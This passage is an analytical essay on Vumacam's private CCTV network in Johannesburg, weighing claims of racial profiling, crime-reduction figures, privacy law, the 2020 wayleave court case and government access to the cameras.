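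Vumacam's denial that it profiles people does not contradict any of this, because the denial covers only the company's own conduct, and Vumacam leaves the response on the street to its customers. Bowling's words show how a likely customer wanted to use surveillance, though Bowling was speaking before Vumacam existed, and Parkhurst was still preparing to install its cameras when the Vice article came out. Kwet does not report that anyone carried out the fingerprint plan.

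Kwet also cites a 2018 advisory from Beagle Watch, the security company that took over CSS Tactical. The advisory mentions skin tone, scars and baggy clothing, which he reads as a list of grounds for suspicion. But its title refers to "describing" a suspicious-looking person, and witnesses do need to describe people. Kwet also calls the advisory's drawings racist, and that objection is harder to answer.

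iSentry's own marketing is more damaging to the claim of neutrality. In CounterPunch in 2017, Kwet described a promotional video in which the software flags a young Black "beggar". Police then force him and an accomplice to the ground at gunpoint. Kwet thought the scene was staged. The software may have started with no idea of who was suspicious, but the people selling it offered customers one.

This kind of suspicion also arises without smart cameras. In August 2019 Doreen Morris, a Black television presenter, opened a criminal case against a resident of Morningside, in Sandton. She had parked on a public street to send an email. The resident found her suspicious and called the security company Fidelity ADT, which called the police. The company later acknowledged that she had done nothing illegal.

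Kwet fears that smart cameras will make such incidents worse. In both Johannesburg logs, people decided who was a vagrant or worth watching closely. If the software made those decisions, Vumacam could fairly answer that software with no concept of race is an improvement on a nervous neighbour.

### The comparison with passes

Thami Nkosi, an organiser with the Right2Know Campaign, a South African group that works on access to information and surveillance, called Vumacam a new form of dompas. He told Kwet that a Black person who enters an area with its cameras is "going to be surveilled". In 2022, Kwet also described the cameras to the Pulitzer Center as a digital equivalent of the passbooks.

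Pearman replied that such claims "purposefully attempt to mislead the public" and create fear where technology is succeeding against crime. She called the activists' concerns malicious, defamatory and baseless propaganda. She said Vumacam's technology is neither capable of mass surveillance nor intended for it, and that nobody can use it to "surveil" people because it was not built to surveil individuals. She accepted that criminals illegally track activists, journalists and business people, sometimes with fatal results.

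Her reply about intention is partly persuasive, since Vumacam sells the network as a defence against crime and Kwet offers no evidence that its managers set out to control Black people. Her claim about capability is hard to accept, because a system that scans every passing number plate and alerts a control room when a man sits down on a kerb can be used to watch individuals, whatever its builders intended.

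Kwet repeated his charge in The Intercept in January 2020, less than two months after Vumacam's denial. He wrote that this kind of racial discrimination was "already happening in South Africa" but gave no new evidence from the country.

The comparison with the pass system is strongest at the edge of a wealthy suburb. Plate cameras at the entrances form what Kwet calls a virtual fence, and Bowling's guards were to ask strangers why they were there. As under the pass system, a Black worker could come in to do a job and still have to explain himself on the way. The history of the passes shows that such checks can be humiliating or dangerous even when they work badly.

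The comparison with apartheid fails on legal grounds. Apartheid law assigned everyone to a racial category. The Mail & Guardian recalls that officials sometimes chose the category by whether a pencil stayed in a person's hair. The category determined where people could live, which schools their children could attend and what work they could do.

South African law no longer restricts people's movement by race, and nobody needs a pass to enter Parkhurst. The cameras also record white motorists, whereas white people were exempt from the dompas. Someone stopped by a private guard may lawfully refuse to show papers or answer questions, although the speaker at the Parkhurst briefing proposed treating that refusal as suspicious in itself.

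## Crime, police access and the law

Vumacam and its customers defend the network mainly by arguing that it reduces crime. A large reduction would weigh heavily against the harms Kwet describes, but the figures behind the claim are weak evidence of one. The courts have not decided whether such a network is lawful, but the provincial government has already started using Vumacam's.

### Do the cameras reduce crime?

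Kwet collected claims about falling crime from people who sold the cameras. Ricky Croock's Fibrehoods advertised a 95% drop in crime in Dunkeld. Ashleigh Parry of Vumacam put the drop in the same suburb at 80%. Croock later said crime was down by as much as 30% in a year in some areas with Vumacam.

From the same starting point, the 80% drop reported for Dunkeld would leave four times as many crimes as the 95% drop. The two figures may cover different periods or offences, but neither came with a starting year or a number of crimes. In a small suburb, a few burglaries can change the percentage considerably. Croock's 30% is a maximum for selected areas, so it doesn't show the average.

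Before-and-after figures can also overstate the effect of cameras. Suburbs tend to buy them after a spell of high crime, as Parkhurst did after its series of thefts, and crime often falls after an unusually bad year even without cameras.

Other figures measure police activity rather than crime. The reported result in Sandton was 85 arrests in seven months, with no figure for convictions. In February 2024 Vumacam claimed more than 400 interceptions a month across Gauteng, according to TechCentral. Vumacam says it flags about 55,000 vehicles a day, which would mean about one interception for every 4,000 flags. That ratio looks worse than it is, because one wanted car can set off many flags. An interception is only a stop, however, and the total does not measure how many of the people stopped had done anything wrong.

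Kwet interviewed "Mark", a resident of Craighall who was helping to bring Vumacam there. Mark said that crime in the area had risen by 20% in each of the previous five years, which would multiply it by about 2.5. He could not think of one incident in four and a half years in which the cameras had "proactively stopped a crime", though he found them very useful for working out afterwards how criminals had got in. His account suggests that footage helps investigators more than it prevents crime, although much of that period came before Vumacam's network, and crime might have risen faster without cameras.

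In 2019, Kwet replied to the industry that no peer-reviewed study had measured CCTV's effect on crime in South Africa. He wrote much the same about Johannesburg's public cameras in the SAIIA briefing of March 2021, after city officials admitted that they had no studies showing an effect. Both statements are more than five years old, and they establish only that the companies' claims lacked independent support at the time.

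He also argued that crime may simply move elsewhere. Brett Fisher, who ran the security company RSS Security Services, told him that criminals "will typically move to the next suburb". James Bowling, Parkhurst's security manager, had told residents the same thing and offered it as a reason to pool their money, saying, "Yes, you are making it someone else's problem."

Suppose burglaries fall from 100 to 70 in a suburb with cameras and rise from 100 to 130 in the one next door. The first suburb can truthfully advertise a 30% drop, although the total for the two suburbs has not changed. Kwet expects an arms race, in which each suburb buys cameras because its neighbour has them. He gives no figures for this, and crime can move away from cameras only if they deter someone. A proper test would compare suburbs that have cameras with similar ones that don't, and count crime in the areas around the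 suburbs with cameras.

### Consent and privacy in public places

In 2019 the Right2Know Campaign and the LCII Foundation, a civil liberties group led by the activist Gavin Borrageiro, argued that Vumacam did not comply with POPIA, South Africa's data protection law. They said the company needed people's consent to collect personal information such as number plates. No company could get consent from every driver who passes its cameras, so the network could hardly operate under this reading of the law. Vumacam replied that it complied with both POPIA and European data protection rules, and its website said that "nothing in the public space is considered private".

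Collen Weapond, one of five members of the Information Regulator, which enforces POPIA, largely agreed with the company. He told Kwet that "there is no reasonable expectation of privacy in public places". He said that if surveillance protected the people it recorded, it was in their legitimate interest and the law permitted it. He also accepted cameras that never switch off, as long as "intelligent surveillance technology" reduced the amount of video processed and recorded. Kwet, by contrast, regards such video analytics as the main danger.

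The legitimate-interest argument is stronger for a resident than for a man whom guards remove from the roadside as a vagrant, because it is hard to see how the camera that led them to him made him safer.

Kwet objected in the SAIIA briefing that the law had not kept up with the technology. Courts had accepted public cameras for decades, but those cameras produced poor pictures of a single place. A linked network can record a person's movements across a city and store them for later searches. A month of number plate scans can show where a driver works, worships and sleeps, which is far more than a single sighting of the car would reveal.

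Weapond gave a preliminary opinion before the main parts of POPIA took effect. It did not bind the Information Regulator then, and it is poor evidence of the regulator's position in 2026.

### The 2020 court case

Anyone who wants to put up a pole beside a Johannesburg road needs a wayleave, a permit for work on the land along the road. Hunter reports that Croock told the High Court the Johannesburg Roads Agency had at first approved Vumacam's poles within 48 hours. Approvals slowed in April 2019, soon after the network's public launch caused controversy. The agency began asking for public consultation and for authorisation from the police, the private security regulator and ward councillors.

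The Johannesburg Roads Agency granted Vumacam 64 wayleaves between October 2019 and March 2020, according to *Vumacam (Pty) Ltd v Johannesburg Roads Agency and Others* (de Gouveia and Robertson, 2020). Another 29 applications were waiting when the agency's permit office closed for the Covid-19 lockdown. On 9 June 2020 the agency announced that it was suspending CCTV applications until further notice, and Vumacam went to court.

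Victor Rambau, the agency's acting head, told the court that Vumacam really wanted permission "to install surveillance cameras to spy on the public" and then sell the footage. He said that neither his agency nor the City had the power to authorise such an invasion of privacy. His affidavit did not explain why the agency had nevertheless already approved 64 applications, according to The Citizen's *Vumacam not empowered to approve Jozi’s CCTVs, argues JRA boss*. Hunter notes that the City also planned to expand its own camera network, so its motives may have been mixed.

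Right2Know and Borrageiro joined the case as friends of the court, outsiders allowed to present arguments. Their lawyers explain in Power & Associates' *Vumacam (Pty) Ltd v Johannesburg Roads Agency and Another* (2020) that the two argued against granting the wayleaves while South Africa had no legal framework for CCTV surveillance. They also wanted the court to revoke the agency's earlier approvals.

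The court ruled for Vumacam on 20 August 2020. Under the by-laws, the agency must issue a wayleave once an application meets the listed requirements, none of which concerns what a camera records. The agency wanted the court to read into the by-laws a further requirement that Vumacam first get approval to collect and use the data, but nobody could name a body that gave such approvals.

The agency also claimed it could wait until better laws existed. The judge replied that it "had no power to decide that the law is deficient" (quoted in Cliffe Dekker Hofmeyr's *Administrative bodies*, 2020). The agency's job was to oversee roadworks. He ordered it to decide the outstanding applications within seven days and give reasons for any refusal. He later refused leave to appeal because he thought the agency had no prospect of winning, and he put his order into effect at once.

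The ruling did not settle whether a private camera network across a city violates the constitutional right to privacy. De Gouveia and Robertson report that the argument might have had merit, but the court considered it irrelevant to the permits. The court also noted that nobody in the case disputed that Vumacam complied with POPIA. This is weaker than a finding that it did comply, especially as Right2Know had publicly disputed its compliance a year earlier. Vumacam can therefore rely on the judgment for its right to put up poles, but the judgment does not decide what the cameras may do.

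The agency had identified a real gap, because in 2020 a company needed a permit to put up a pole but did not need advance approval to collect data from the camera on it.

### Licences and by-laws

Vumacam described itself as a technology company, but after its launch Right2Know found that it had no private security licence and complained. The private security regulator then charged Vumacam with operating without one. Hunter also found that the company received its licence to run a communications network only in May 2019, although its first cameras had gone live the year before. Neither Vumacam nor the communications regulator would answer his questions, so the suspicion that it ran the network without a licence remains unconfirmed.

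Swart found that Vumacam had made misleading statements about its video management software's credentials under the General Data Protection Regulation, the European Union's privacy law. Vumacam then removed the claim from its website. These episodes are a reason not to take the company's assurances of compliance on trust, though they do not show that it misused footage.

Municipalities have since taken an interest in private cameras. TechCentral reported in March 2025 that Johannesburg was "under fire" over a CCTV by-law. Ekurhuleni, the municipality east of Johannesburg, set a deadline of November 2026 for registering cameras. A city can use a register to find out who is filming its streets, but controlling what the owners' software looks for and who may see the results would require other rules.

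### How public authorities gained access

Johannesburg's public network began around 2003 with 16 cameras, which Business Against Crime installed to protect banks. The City took over around 2008 and built a network of 216 cameras for about 51 million rand. In 2015 it began work on a control centre that cost another 71 million. By the time of the SAIIA briefing, the centre had 512 cameras and was testing facial recognition from the Chinese company Huawei where cameras could get a clear view of faces.

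Officials told Kwet they hoped to use facial recognition to police undocumented people and video analytics to police service delivery protests, in which residents demonstrate over failures in services such as water, electricity and housing. They were also considering taking in live video from Vumacam, two universities and drones belonging to banks. These plans went well beyond robbery and car theft, the crimes that had made private cameras popular in the suburbs. Kwet does not report that the City carried out the plans.

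The national police were friendlier to Vumacam than the Roads Agency was. In a letter that the company used in its court case, a police brigadier called Vumacam "a critical component" in the fight against crime. He said it was part of Eyes and Ears, a scheme through which private guards pass information to the police, and he expected the network to spread across Gauteng and then the country.

In 2019 Vumacam said the police needed a subpoena to get its data. Kwet thought the terms were vague. He wrote that city police might be able to watch live video, or look through the software's records first and request the footage afterwards.

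Gauteng's agreement of February 2024 gave the provincial government much broader access, covering about 6,000 cameras. Vehicles wanted in other provinces would also trigger alerts if they entered Gauteng. Vumacam said it anonymised data and kept operators' screens dark until an alert brought up a particular camera. Dark screens limit idle watching, but anonymising data protects people less when the police are the users, because they can look up the owner of a number plate. A subpoena also makes the police justify a particular request, and standing access removes that check unless the agreement replaces it.

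The provincial legislature's safety committee welcomed the agreement but seems to have misunderstood it. The legislature's statement, *Gauteng Legislature’s Safety Committee applauds partnership between GPG and Vuma Cam*, describes 6,000 cameras "planned for deployment in crime hotspots", but most were already installed where Vumacam had found paying customers. The committee promised to monitor the effect on crime in townships, business districts and schools.

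The province has also installed 960 of its own cameras, which caused a political row in May 2026. In *Another Lesufi failure*, a statement for the opposition Democratic Alliance, Waters (2026) complained that the province had spent 124.5 million rand on them and that 269, or 28%, were not working. That money did not pay for access to Vumacam's cameras. It comes to about 130,000 rand per camera, roughly four times what Vumacam budgeted per camera in 2019, although the two figures may not cover the same equipment.

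The Gauteng Provincial Government replied that the "overwhelming majority" of the cameras still worked, though the figure was only 72%. It called maintenance a normal cost of any large network and accused the opposition of seeking political gain. Damp batteries and faulty inverters had caused many of the failures. Vandals had damaged 36 of the 89 sites that were offline, according to MyBroadband's *People are breaking public CCTV cameras in South Africa* (2026).

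Neither side mentioned privacy. Waters supported more crime-fighting technology and wanted the province to repair the cameras. This fits Kwet's 2019 observation that the country's two largest parties were enthusiastic about smart CCTV.

A murder inquiry soon gave the province a stronger case for the network. Between July and 16 September 2026, the bodies of nine women were found in Ekurhuleni, and police were investigating whether the deaths were connected. ITWeb's *Thousands of cameras to help catch Ekurhuleni killer* (2026) reported that the province had offered investigators its own cameras and the 7,271 Vumacam cameras it could access. The province said the cameras could help trace movements and supply evidence, but it announced no lead or arrest that had come from them.

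Few people would object to detectives searching footage in such a case, but how useful the footage is depends on how quickly they request it. If Vumacam's 30-day storage limit still applied, footage from July would have been deleted by mid-September unless someone had saved a copy.

Cape Town is having a similar argument about a city-run camera network. In the opinion article *Watching the watchers*, Adams (2026) objects to the network's vague safeguards and points to South Africa's history of surveillance. Public ownership gives voters someone to hold responsible, unlike Vumacam's model, but it does not by itself protect the people on camera.

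### Kwet's remedies

Kwet does not think that better data protection rules would be enough. In the SAIIA briefing he proposed these measures:

- Abolish city surveillance control centres.
- Ban video analytics in places open to the public, perhaps with rare exceptions such as detecting a body on a railway track.
- Ban plug-in surveillance networks and stop camera networks from extending beyond a single site.
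- Limit how densely cameras and other sensors can cover public places.
- Publish the City's information and policies on surveillance.
- Let local committees decide which limited forms of surveillance, if any, to allow.

Kwet also wanted street lights, police who answer for abuses, and policies to reduce poverty, unemployment and inequality, which he regards as the causes of violent crime.

If the network works as Vumacam says, the ban on analytics would make it much less effective against crime. The ban would cover iSentry as well as number plate recognition, which produces most of the network's reported arrests. The single-site rule would bring back the old problem of losing getaway cars at the suburb's boundary. Kwet accepts these losses because he thinks any legal limit on a finished network could be lifted in a crisis or after a change of government.

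Kwet would let residents decide through local committees, but many residents of suburbs such as Parkhurst wanted cameras. Unless the workers who pass through these suburbs could also vote, a committee could approve the system he wants to ban.

Detroit took a milder approach after protests over police use of facial recognition on a camera network paid for by local businesses. In 2021 its city council passed a law requiring more openness and public involvement in decisions about surveillance, but the network continued to grow. Hunter points out that the council dropped two provisions from the model bill, one to punish officials who misused the technology and another to review existing systems.

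Kwet's programme would be slow to help people who live with violent crime. Reducing inequality takes decades, and a household that fears armed robbers wants help now. Kwet replies that there are no shortcuts, even if cameras catch or prevent some additional crimes. Street lights would be quicker, but he offers no evidence that they would reduce crime in Johannesburg, which is the kind of evidence he demands from the camera companies.

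Hunter understands this objection from experience. In early 2019 he had just finished a television interview against Vumacam, at a house with a Vumacam pole right outside, when two men robbed him and the crew at gunpoint. He still opposes the network, but he is certain that "very many" people want the cameras, and he blames the state for failing to keep them safe.
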